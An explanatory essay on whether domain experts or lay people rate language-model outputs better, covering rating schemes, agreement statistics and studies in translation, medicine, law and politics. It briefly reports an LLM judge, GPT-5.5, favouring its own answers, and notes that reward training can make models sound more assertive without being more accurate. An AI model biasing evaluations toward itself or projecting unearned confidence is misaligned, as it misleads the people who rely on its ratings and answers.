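# Whether domain experts are better annotators of model outputs than lay people

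## Rating model outputs, and the argument against using experts

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Software can check some of that text, such as the answer to a sum, but developers and researchers still depend on people to rate advice, explanations and summaries. These people are called annotators, or raters. Many are lay people working in their spare time. Others are professionals, such as doctors who rate medical answers and lawyers who rate legal ones, usually for much higher pay. Professionals bring knowledge to the job, but they also bring habits and opinions they formed long before it, and one can argue that these make them worse annotators than lay people.

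Suppose a tenant asks a model whether her landlord may keep the deposit. An annotator can score the answer, say from 1 to 5 for accuracy, or compare it with a second answer and pick the better one. He can also mark each error and classify it. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points to a scheme from translation work with more than 100 error types. Finally, he can check the answer against a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as "gives the deadline for returning the deposit".

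For this question, a housing lawyer is a domain expert, someone with training or practice in the subject of the text. A patent lawyer is a near-expert, someone trained in the wider field but not in that subject. Nearly everyone else is a lay annotator, and a lay annotator hired through an online platform is a crowd worker.

The most obvious use of the ratings is to compare models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), clinical specialists compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had written which, and their choices were used to rank the systems. The researchers then gave the same pairs to LLM judges, language models that rate model outputs. The judges mostly agreed with the specialists about the best system but disagreed about the order of the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its ratings correlated slightly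 negatively with the specialists' (a rank correlation of −0.200, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Counting this as a fault in GPT-5.5 means treating the specialists' choices as reference labels, which are labels assumed to be correct when checking other raters. If the specialists had shared an unusual preference, a judge without it would have scored lower.

Developers also train language models on ratings. They fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers annotators will prefer, then adjust the language model until its answers score higher on the reward model. An annotator's dislike of bullet points can therefore make the language model use fewer of them, even for users who don't mind them.

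### Who annotates, and what papers disclose

Natural language processing researchers have moved from crowd workers towards experts. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of human annotation from 1,603 papers in the field, published between 2018 and 2025. The papers contain 2,667 annotation tasks, about half of which involved rating model outputs. Between 2018–2021 and 2022–2025, the share of tasks that went to crowd workers fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, and the share whose annotators had specialised knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%.

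The size of that rise is somewhat uncertain. When two human coders classified the same task by level of expertise, they chose the same category only 52.1% of the time, partly because papers describe their annotators vaguely. The direction of the change is easier to believe, since crowdsourcing fell over the same years. The sample also came from a search of titles and abstracts for words such as "crowdsourcing" and "expert evaluation", so the percentages describe papers that emphasize annotation.

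The papers report annotation details unevenly. In total, 86.5% of tasks are counted as having a statement of expertise, but that figure includes every task the extraction classed as needing no special knowledge, about two fifths of the total. Of the tasks where expertise could matter, more than a fifth had no such statement. Authors mentioned training for 18.7% of tasks, though they may have trained annotators for others without reporting it. They released usable guidelines for 34.1% of all tasks. They gave no measure of agreement between annotators for 502 of 766 tasks in the earlier period and 1,103 of 1,901 in the later one, though some of those tasks had only one annotator. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors document model evaluations less fully than dataset building. This matters because claims that one model beats another often rest on such evaluations, and readers often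 can't tell whether the raters' opinions drove the result.

### Three lawyers and a deposit

A personal standard is a criterion that an annotator applies even though the task neither states nor implies it. For example, suppose three lawyers are instructed to rate the accuracy and completeness of the answer about the deposit from 1 to 5, and all three give it a 3.

The first lawyer took off points because the answer omits the landlord's legal duty to list his deductions in writing. The instructions don't mention this duty, but they do mention completeness, and a tenant who doesn't know about the duty may lose money she could have recovered. The task therefore implies that the answer should include it, and the lawyer's lower rating reflects legal knowledge.

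The second lawyer dislikes bullet points. She finds them unfit for legal advice, and the answer is full of them. Bullet points make an answer neither less accurate nor less complete, so this is a personal standard. (It would be a murkier case if the instructions also listed clarity. Then she would be applying a stated criterion in her own way.)

The third lawyer's rating is harder to classify. The answer relies on a doctrine that some courts accept but that he and a fair number of other lawyers consider mistaken. Only someone with legal training could raise his objection, so in one sense he is using the expertise the client paid for. Yet a colleague with the same training who accepts the doctrine would have given the answer a 5. Whether his criterion is personal depends on what the client wanted, which the word "accuracy" doesn't specify. It is personal if the client wanted to find answers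 that a competent lawyer could defend, but not if the client wanted each lawyer's honest opinion of the law.

Only the first deduction, then, clearly reflects knowledge, and even that leaves some room for opinion, because two lawyers who both know about the duty can still disagree over whether to deduct one point or three for omitting it. Someone who sees only the three scores, all of them 3s, can't tell the lawyers apart.

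### What goes into a score

Statisticians handle this by splitting a score into parts:

x_ij = m + q_i + s_j + p_ij + e_ij

Here x_ij is the score that rater j gives to answer i, and m is the average score over all answers and raters. The answer's quality, q_i, raises or lowers the score from that average. The rater's severity, s_j, is a general tendency to score low or high, and a strict rater has a negative s_j. (In error marking, "severity" also means how serious an error is; here it describes the rater.) The term p_ij is the amount that this rater's particular standards add to or subtract from this answer's score. Chance, e_ij, covers slips, tiredness and indecision between a 3 and a 4.

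The average score is 3.5, and the answer is half a point better than average, so it deserves a 4. The second lawyer marks everyone half a point low, takes off a full point for the bullet points, and adds half a point because she happens to be in a good mood. Her score is 3.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.

Opinion enters through s_j and p_ij, and the two do different damage. If every rater reads every answer, severity lowers all of a strict rater's scores alike and leaves the ranking of the models intact. It does harm when the strict raters happen to read mostly one model's answers, and analysts can often correct for it statistically. When a rater compares two answers, severity drops out altogether, because the same person stands on both sides:

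x_1j − x_2j = (q_1 − q_2) + (p_1j − p_2j) + (e_1j − e_2j)

The particular standards remain in the comparison. If one answer has bullet points and the other has none, the second lawyer's penalty still counts in full. The argument against using experts is therefore mostly about p_ij.

Researchers have fitted models of this kind to real ratings. *Rating the Raters* (2026) has one for hate speech that combines a severity for each rater with a correction for each pairing of rater and survey question. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), several human and machine raters scored teachers' answers on two tasks. The human raters' severity stayed fairly stable across the two tasks. On the second task, their scoring also shifted with the scenario the teachers had responded to, more than the machines' scoring did. This is the distinction between s_j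 and p_ij, although teachers, not language models, wrote the texts.

The formula can't separate p_ij from e_ij when each rater scores each answer only once. Separating them takes a second score from the same rater, or a pattern in the rater's scores, such as low marks for every answer with bullet points. The two terms combined can contain a lot of noise, so some of what looks like a rater's philosophy is probably chance. Elangovan and colleagues cite research on recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed a rating when they rated the same item again after a short time.

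The other limit, which matters more for the question of experts, is that the formula accounts only for differences between raters, not for tastes or gaps in knowledge they all share. If every lawyer on the panel dislikes bullet points, the analyst will attribute the lower ratings to low quality, q_i. Similarly, if no lay annotator knows about the landlord's duty, an answer that omits it will lose no points and look better than it is.

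### Agreement and validity

Agreement, or reliability, is how closely the ratings of different annotators match on the same items. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters coincide, and its weakness is that raters coincide by luck too. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to such measures, gives the formula as

kappa = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

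where P_o is the observed share of matching labels and P_e is the share one would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label.

Suppose two raters each accept 80 of 100 answers. They both accept 70, both reject 10, and disagree on the other 20, so P_o is 0.80. If each had accepted 80% of the answers at random, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so P_e is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which means the raters achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each had accepted 50 answers instead, and they still agreed on 80, P_e would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60, because raters who accept half the answers agree by chance less often than raters who accept most of them.

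Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered scales, giving partial credit for near misses. In *PRISM* (2026), 15 senior researchers scored parts of peer reviews to check an LLM judge. On whether the reviews' comments were grounded, 98.0% of the judge's scores fell within one point of the researchers' scores, a standard that is easy to meet on a short scale, but weighted kappa was only 0.465.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed among raters to the disagreement expected if they had assigned the same labels at random. It works for any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and can treat a gap of three points as worse than a gap of one. It can seem too low when most raters agree. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 310 of 336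 multiple-choice items (92.26%), yet alpha was 0.34. The researchers concluded that alpha gave too much weight to single differing responses. That explanation has some merit, but agreement between two of three experts is also a very low bar, since three people always meet it on a yes-or-no question.

Elangovan and colleagues raise a better objection to chance correction. When a model is good and most of its answers are rated 4, a few disagreements over whether a bad answer is a 1 or a 2 can lower alpha while barely changing the percentage of agreement. They recommend reporting both figures and examining agreement item by item.

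The intraclass correlation suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, so it approaches 1 when q_i varies much more than the other terms. One version counts differences in severity as disagreement, while another ignores them, so a rater who is always a point stricter than the others doesn't lower it. Ordinary correlations also ignore severity, so they can hide large differences between raters. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), language models scored essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average severity differed by as much as 219 points.

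Agreement also depends on the criterion, and it rises when ratings are averaged. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support answers, and their weighted kappa ranged from 0.80 on a factor named Soothe to 0.40 on one named Endorse (with so few answers, the second figure could plausibly be anything from 0.04 to 0.64). In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated model outputs from 1 to 5, and the average correlation between two of them was only 0.158. An LLM judge matched the experts' mean score much better than that, but the comparison favors the judge, because averaging 16 people's scores removes most of their private standards and slips. If all pairs of experts were about equally correlated, an ordinary expert would correlate at roughly 0.34 with the mean of the other 15, which is a fairer bar for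 the judge.

None of these coefficients measures validity, which is how well the ratings capture the quality they are supposed to capture. They are computed from the ratings alone, but checking validity requires outside evidence, such as a statute, a patient's outcome or a proof. Three lawyers who all dislike bullet points may agree closely because they are rating the formatting instead of the legal content. James warns that uniform groups of experts may agree closely while amplifying a shared bias, and that low agreement can come from real ambiguity in the material. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly warns that LLM judges tend to agree with one another more than people do and can hide disagreements worth knowing about.

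Reference labels can be wrong too. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, asked crowd workers which sense of the word "president" applied in each of 177 passages. The majority differed from the experts' label once, on a passage about the Egyptian president's plan to visit Libya. The expert label was "head of a company", and nine of ten workers voted against it. Scoring the workers by agreement with the reference label counts their answer as a mistake.

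### The argument in five premises

The same paper contains an early form of the case against experts. Snow and colleagues had crowd workers rate the emotions in 100 news headlines that six experts had already rated. Individual experts did better than individual workers. An expert's ratings correlated at 0.580 with those of the other experts, compared with 0.433 for a crowd worker's, and matching one expert took the average of about four workers. But when the researchers trained simple prediction programs on the labels, a single set of crowd labels, pieced together from several workers, produced a better program than a single expert's labels on five of seven scales. They hypothesized that "individual labelers (including experts) tend to have a strong bias", and that drawing the labels from several workers dilutes it. They didn't test this explanation, which is more about one labeler versus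 several than about experts versus lay people.

Applied to what language models write, and stated in full, the argument runs:

1. Experts apply personal standards when they rate model outputs.
2. These standards change the ratings materially, enough to affect which answers or models come out ahead.
3. Lay annotators are freer of such influence.
4. The loss outweighs what experts contribute through their knowledge.
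5. The design of the task cannot remove it, whether through guidelines, scales, training or statistics.

Therefore experts are worse annotators of model outputs than lay people.

*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the first premise. Nine experts scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, and the researchers tried to get a small language model to reproduce each expert's scores. Without examples, the model matched one expert's scores exactly 33.78% of the time and another's 2.33% of the time. That gap fits the idea that experts score by different standards, but it could also exist because some experts scored more harshly or because they read different proposals.

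The second premise requires the variation in p_ij to be comparable in size to the differences in q_i. A lawyer's distaste for bullet points may determine which of two good answers they prefer, but it hardly matters when one answer is right and the other would get the tenant evicted.

Without the third premise, the argument would apply equally to every annotator. Lay people have tastes and politics too, so the premise holds only if their standards affect their ratings less than experts' standards do, or at least cancel out better in the average score.

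The fourth premise requires comparing two kinds of error that have no common measure. An expert who deducts a point for bullet points and a lay annotator who misses the landlord's duty may each be off by one point, but the second mistake can cost the tenant her deposit. Which kind of error matters more will depend on the subject and on what the ratings are for.

The fifth premise is the easiest to overlook. The first four could all be true of experts working from vague instructions, in which case it would make sense to keep the experts and rewrite the instructions.

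## Errors that experts find and lay annotators miss

The fourth premise, that experts' opinions harm their ratings more than their knowledge improves them, depends on how much lay people miss. If lay people miss enough errors, an expert whose opinions affect every rating could still be the better annotator. The cleanest measurement of what they miss comes from machine translation, where researchers had crowd workers and professionals rate the same texts on the same scale.

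### Crowd workers and translators on one scale

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) took its texts from the 2020 round of WMT, a machine translation competition. It used 2,000 short passages of Chinese news, each with ten English translations, two of them by people, and 1,418 passages of English news, each with ten German translations, three of them by people. Machines produced the rest. Those machines are long out of date, but the experiment is still a good test of raters.

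Raters saw each translation beside its original, with the rest of the document in view, and scored it from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect meaning and grammar). Crowd workers gave each translation one score. Professional translators, six for each language pair, gave each translation three scores between them, without knowing which system had produced it. The average scores came out as follows:

| Translations | Crowd workers | Professionals |
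|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English, two human | 5.03 and 5.09 | 4.29 and 4.34 |
| Chinese to English, eight machine | 4.83 to 5.11 | 3.89 to 4.03 |
| English to German, three human | 5.04 to 5.31 | 4.32 to 5.16 |
| English to German, seven machine | 4.85 to 5.11 | 3.32 to 3.95 |

For Chinese to English, the crowd workers' average scores were all between 4.83 and 5.11. They ranked a machine translation first, one human translation second and the other seventh. The professionals ranked both human translations above all eight machine translations. In their scores, the gap between the lower-ranked human translation and the best machine translation was 0.26 points, almost twice the 0.14-point spread among the machine translations.

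The crowd workers did better in German, where they ranked two of the three human translations first but put the third behind two machine translations. The third was a paraphrase in which linguists had deliberately changed the wording and sentence structure as much as they could. The professionals scored it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

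Both groups rated the same texts on the same scale, so the differences between their ratings mainly reflect expertise. In the competition, crowd workers had ranked a human translation from Chinese last of nine, but they had used a scale from 0 to 100 and compared each text with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original. If the professionals had only reversed that ranking using a different method, nobody could have told whether the raters or the method caused the change.

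Expertise may not be the only reason the crowd workers' averages bunch together. Carelessness is hard to rule out, because workers who click 5 without reading closely also produce averages near 5. The number of scores can't explain the bunching. The professionals gave three scores per translation and the crowd workers gave one, but fewer scores make averages noisier, which would spread them out.

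To find out what explained the professionals' scores, Freitag and colleagues had a separate group of professionals mark and classify every error, with more points for more serious ones. In German, the machine translations collected 2.9 times as many error points as the two ordinary human translations. The ratio was 4.3 for mistranslations and 2.0 for awkward style. In English, it was 1.9 for mistranslations and 1.5 for awkward style. The human advantage was thus larger for wrong meanings than for awkward phrasing, which is more a matter of taste. This suggests that the professionals' scores reflected more than a preference for the way people write.

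The professionals also differed in their standards. One of the German raters marked awkward style often, while another rarely did. The harshest German rater gave about 1.45 times as many error points as the most lenient. For Chinese to English the figure was about 1.8, which is larger than the 1.5-fold gap between machine and human translations. Some of this variation is chance, because the raters read different documents. The human translations still scored clearly better, because each rater marked all ten versions of every document they received, so a harsh rater was harsh to all of them. In this experiment, the professionals' differing standards had little effect on the ranking, but the crowd workers' lack of knowledge distorted it a lot.

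### Planted errors in chatbot answers

Unlike translators, people rating a chatbot's advice usually have no original to check it against. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how well people judge answers in that situation. They had GPT-4 answer 40 everyday questions in twelve ways. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors and some contained spelling or grammar mistakes, and each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress.

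The researchers recruited 377 crowd workers to compare the answers in pairs and turned their choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which everyone here started at 1,000. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

When Wu and Aji asked crowd workers only about accuracy, short answers with several major factual errors got an Elo rating of 955 and short correct answers got 963. At those ratings, a correct answer would beat a badly wrong one 51% of the time. When 20 "experts" judged the same two kinds of answer, the ratings were 787 and 1,040, and the correct answer would win 81% of the time.

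These experts, however, had no training in the subjects of the questions. They held master's degrees from English-speaking countries, and the researchers had removed questions that needed specialist knowledge. They were in effect well-educated lay annotators, and they spent about two minutes on each comparison, whereas the crowd workers' interface made them wait at least 20 seconds. Someone without a degree could also have doubted the coffee advice. The comparison is therefore better evidence for paying people to read carefully than for hiring professionals.

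The experts were also biased towards long answers. In their overall judgments, long answers with one minor factual error were rated 1,137, ahead of short correct answers at 1,029. On helpfulness, they rated long correct answers 229 points above short ones, while the crowd workers' gap was 62. But the definition of helpfulness they were given included depth, which explains part of this gap. Over the whole experiment, they favoured long answers less than the crowd workers, GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude did. Their ratings are also rough, since they made only 200 comparisons among twelve kinds of answer.

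### Why better texts are harder to rate

Lay annotators can spot a garbled sentence as well as anyone. Early language models produced many such sentences, but newer ones produce hardly any, so finding the remaining errors increasingly requires domain knowledge. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter makes this case in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?* (2023). He describes an experiment in which therapists and lay people rated "reflections", sentences in which a therapist rephrases what a patient has just said. The two groups' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74 for reflections by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but only 0.44 for those by its successor, GPT-3. Reiter suggests that GPT-3's faults were subtler, or that its fluency misled the lay people.

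If most of the newer model's texts are decent, the scores of any two raters, even two therapists, will correlate less. This could also explain at least part of the drop.

The researchers also included reflections by real therapists, which were identical in both rounds. Raters judged them less coherent when they appeared among GPT-3's texts than among GPT-2's, and the drop was considerably larger for lay people. One lay rater called the same human reflection coherent in the first round and incoherent in the second. Lay people seem to rely more on comparison with the other texts they are shown, perhaps because they have a less fixed idea of what a good reflection is.

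Reiter also gives a counterexample from 2009, when he and his colleagues had both experts and lay people evaluate weather forecasts and the results didn't differ much. Forecasts are written for the public, and most people have read hundreds of them. Experts have less to add when lay people already know what a good text must do.

### Medical answers: doctors, lay people and patients

The prediction for modern chatbots is that lay people will find their answers about equally good while professionals still see differences. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found roughly that, with one exception. They took 30 questions that people had posted on a medical forum and had three leading models of 2025 answer them. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written which. The average scores were:

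| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Trustworthiness (lay) | Actionability (lay) | Ease of understanding (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.98 | 4.36 | 3.83 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 3.91 | 3.87 | 4.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 3.83 | 3.65 | 4.20 |

The physicians' scores for the best and worst models differ by 1.21 points on completeness and 0.54 on accuracy. The lay people's scores differ by 0.15 on trustworthiness, which could easily be chance. The exception is actionability (whether the answer gives clear steps to take), on which the lay people separated the models about as well as the physicians did on accuracy, and in the same order.

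The GPT-5 answers that physicians found more accurate were somewhat harder for lay people to understand (a correlation of −0.37). A developer who trained a model only on ease of understanding might therefore make its medical advice less accurate.

One flaw in the comparison, which the translation experiment avoided, is that the two groups rated different things. Physicians might not have separated the models on trustworthiness either. The researchers had also capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its completeness scores. And the physicians, who worked in fields such as radiology and dermatology, were only near-experts on many of the questions. Still, trustworthiness was the lay rating closest to a judgment of whether the advice was right, and it barely correlated with the physicians' accuracy ratings for two of the three models (0.03 for GPT-5 and 0.12 for Claude,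 compared with 0.47 for Gemini).

An older experiment supports this more directly, because physicians first sorted the answers by accuracy. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians graded 150 answers from an early language model, and 44% fell into a low-accuracy group. The researchers then showed samples to about 100 lay people, mixed with answers that doctors had written on a health website. On average, the lay people found the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they were inclined to follow them. Some of the doctors' answers were hasty and full of typing errors, which probably narrowed the gap, but employers hire experts so that typing errors don't count as heavily as medical ones.

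Lay people can also judge model outputs more harshly than experts do. For *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 4,257 text consultations between cancer patients and oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients then rated both sets of answers. In the 1,893 cases that involved a treatment decision, the oncologists judged 96.9% of GPT-4's answers fully accurate, compared with 98.0% of the physicians'. The patients found 93.3% of the physicians' answers at least moderately trustworthy, but only 50.7% of GPT-4's.

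If the oncologists were right about accuracy, the patients distrusted many accurate answers. This is also a failure to tell good answers from bad, though it errs on the side of caution. Patients with medical knowledge could respond the same way, since a patient may reasonably want more than accuracy before she trusts someone with her treatment.

Both groups also rated empathy on the same five-point scale and reached opposite verdicts. In the treatment cases, the oncologists gave one of the top two grades to 47% of GPT-4's answers and 30% of the physicians'. The patients gave those grades to 17% of GPT-4's answers and 70% of the physicians'. Oncologists know what a sympathetic message usually looks like, but having cancer may be the more relevant expertise here, because patients know how it feels to receive one.

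So the fourth premise looks wrong for accuracy and completeness, at least in medicine and translation. Lay people's ratings on those criteria, or on the closest ones they could rate, were often too weakly related to quality for experts' quirks to make lay people the better annotators. The premise is more likely to hold when the criterion is the effect on the reader.

### Legal answers

In law, most studies have given lawyers and lay people different texts, so the comparison is less direct. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) found that lay participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on lawyers'. The model's advice was also harder to read. On a readability index where higher scores mean more complex text, it averaged 72 and the lawyers' advice averaged 57. The researchers suspected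 that participants mistook complexity for quality, but hadn't tested this. If so, lay readers might trust an answer more because it is harder to understand.

Lawyers might not have seen through the model's advice either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes an experiment by Salinas and colleagues in which sixteen US law professors, also unaware of the source, preferred models' short answers to those of their peers. Professors and lay people may therefore lean the same way on average, but averages from two separate experiments can't show whether they would pick out the same answers as wrong, which is what matters for choosing annotators.

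### Errors that experts miss

Experts catch more errors than lay people, but often far from all of them. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians read answers from ChatGPT 3.5, by then an old model, to 70 questions about medication. A specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years of experience reported factual errors in 39 of the answers. Two residents, who were near-experts, reported fewer: the one with a single year of experience reported errors in 32 answers, and the one with four years in 23. The specialist therefore objected to at least 16 answers that the more experienced resident let pass. Some of those objections may have been matters of opinion, but probably not all of them were.

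When only one of two annotators flags a claim, the flag alone doesn't show whether the other missed an error or the first raised a false alarm. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *DeepFact* by hiding claims with known answers among the claims that specialists were checking in AI-written research reports. The conditions favored the specialists, who had each published in the field, proposed the research questions, and picked the three reports they felt surest about. They also knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four out of five of those claims were unsupported, so an annotator who rejected everything would have scored about 80%, and the specialists evidently accepted too many.

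The specialists may have lacked time rather than knowledge, since each report had 40 claims and checking one could mean reading several papers. Experts can also know a field well without knowing how language models fail in it. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) explains that experts who didn't check a system's citations properly were short of time, and that many probably didn't know language models invent references. One of these experts did notice that the system had treated two mutually exclusive states as compatible, which takes knowledge of the subject.

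When annotators miss errors, the reference labels are wrong too. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) describes how researchers re-examined MedExpert, a set of medical answers in which annotators had marked errors. They gave medical experts 124 sections where an LLM judge disagreed with the original label. The experts confirmed errors that the first annotators had missed, although some of the disputed sections were arguably outside what those annotators were supposed to mark.

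Huang and colleagues had an AI checker review the specialists' labels and submit evidence wherever it disagreed. The specialist then decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen from 60.8% to 90.9%. Some of the gain came from the checkers, because a specialist who accepted everything a good checker proposed would have improved too. But the specialists did better at weighing two written arguments than at finding every error alone.

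### When the model is right and the expert is wrong

Weighing arguments becomes more important as models catch up with the people who grade them. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists, along with their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, got 49 of them right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong because they differed from the specialists' solutions. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in those solutions, and each corrected solution matched the model's answer.

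A little probability makes clear why this was to be expected. Let a be the share of problems the model gets right and b the share the expert gets right. Assume that their mistakes are independent and that they never arrive at the same wrong answer. They then agree only when both are right, so they disagree with probability 1 − ab, and the chance that the model is right when they disagree is

P(model right | disagreement) = a(1 − b) / (1 − ab)

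If an expert is right 95% of the time and the model 60% of the time, the formula gives 0.03 / 0.43, so the model is right in about 7% of their disagreements. Marking every disagreement against the model is then a sensible rule. If the model is right 98% of the time, the formula gives 0.049 / 0.069, or about 71%, so most of the "errors" the same expert finds are her own mistakes.

Real mistakes aren't independent. Some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a specialist and a model could have made the same error, and comparing their answers would not have revealed it. Chandra and colleagues also had an advantage over most graders because their problems had definite numerical answers that were hard to guess. A mismatch was therefore obvious, and a second calculation could settle it.

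Suppose a physicist gives a model's explanation 2 out of 5 because she believes a step is wrong, but the step is right. Nobody can find her mistake by recalculating the score. If her colleagues share the mistake, their agreement will hide it, and a model trained on the scores may learn to repeat it. To others, she appears to be applying a personal standard, even though she is trying to rate accuracy.

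Lay annotators would be guessing, so none of this is a reason to give them the work. But it does mean that an expert's unaided verdict is worth less when she grades a model that is better than she is, and that she should have to give reasons someone can check. Checking those reasons also takes a lot of work. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) warns that in long arguments, experts often have to work out the solution in detail themselves before they can spot a logical error. A typical problem in Chandra and colleagues' collection would take a world expert up to about a day without AI, and a physicist from a neighboring specialty considerably longer. A grader with twenty minutes can check little more than whether the answer superficially resembles physics.

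## Lay annotators' own biases and political opinions

The argument's third premise is that personal standards affect lay annotators' ratings less than experts'. This seems somewhat plausible at first, because crowd workers probably have no opinion on disputed points of landlord law. But they do have political opinions, a sense of decency and an idea of what a knowledgeable person sounds like. When they can't check an answer's claims, they may rely on these more than an expert would.

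### Confident wording

Researchers can test the last of these directly, by changing an answer's tone and watching what happens to the ratings. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, did this with five language models of the time, which summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. The researchers placed hidden instructions before some of the requests. One told the model to respond assertively, as if it knew the topic very well, and another to sound cautious and uncertain. Two more asked for long, technical words or for language suited to a child. Crowd workers, who couldn't see these instructions, then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers also checked a sample themselves, as a rough estimate of the truth. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the shares marked as containing a factual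 error were:

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but the crowd workers reported errors less than a third as often in the assertive answers. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the workers should have reported fewer errors in them. Complex language made little difference to what the workers reported.

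The workers' instructions were to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and didn't mention tone as a sign of accuracy. Workers who judged accuracy by confidence were therefore applying their own standard, though probably not one they would have defended. Many workers seem to have shared it, since it shows up in their combined labels.

The researchers' own column is less reliable. They weren't specialists in the subjects, they knew what they were testing, and their percentages seem to come from only about 60 answers per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The workers' figures come from several times as many answers, which makes the difference between 2.2% and 7.1% more trustworthy.

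The workers also let their overall impression of an answer affect specific judgments. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a request with an answer to a different one. This made the answer irrelevant but did not change whether its facts were true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still reported more factual errors in these answers.

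When other workers gave each answer a single score for quality, refusals lowered the score most and factual errors much less. Quality scores correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. This could partly be because good answers tend to sound confident. But training a model on such scores may make it more confident without making it more accurate. Llama 2, which Meta had trained against a reward model, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same quality score. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways too.

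All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. The reason for the effect probably still applies, since a reader who can't judge the content of an answer still notices its tone.

### Political slant in model outputs

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, and Republicans saw the slant as stronger.

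Republican and Democratic raters mostly agreed on the direction of the slant but not on its size. A developer who used such ratings to make a model neutral would therefore get a different model with a Republican panel than with a Democratic one.

Some of what these raters noticed was plainly in the text. An Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance. The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and raters judged it left-leaning. People don't need professional training to notice that one side of a familiar debate is missing, and a lay panel with members from both sides may be quite good at it.

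When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less biased and better. The balanced answers may in fact have been better, but Hall warned that answers users find neutral may not be factually correct, and that factually correct answers may not seem neutral to users. If annotators reward balance on a question that has a settled answer, they will favor a model that presents the question as open.

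People also prefer models that share their politics. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose a left-leaning chatbot over a right-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Since most moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, it may have had some appeal apart from its politics, but conservatives were still about 40 percentage points more likely than moderates to choose the right-leaning one. The participants were users choosing a chatbot, not annotators, but an annotator who picks the better of two political answers makes a similar choice.

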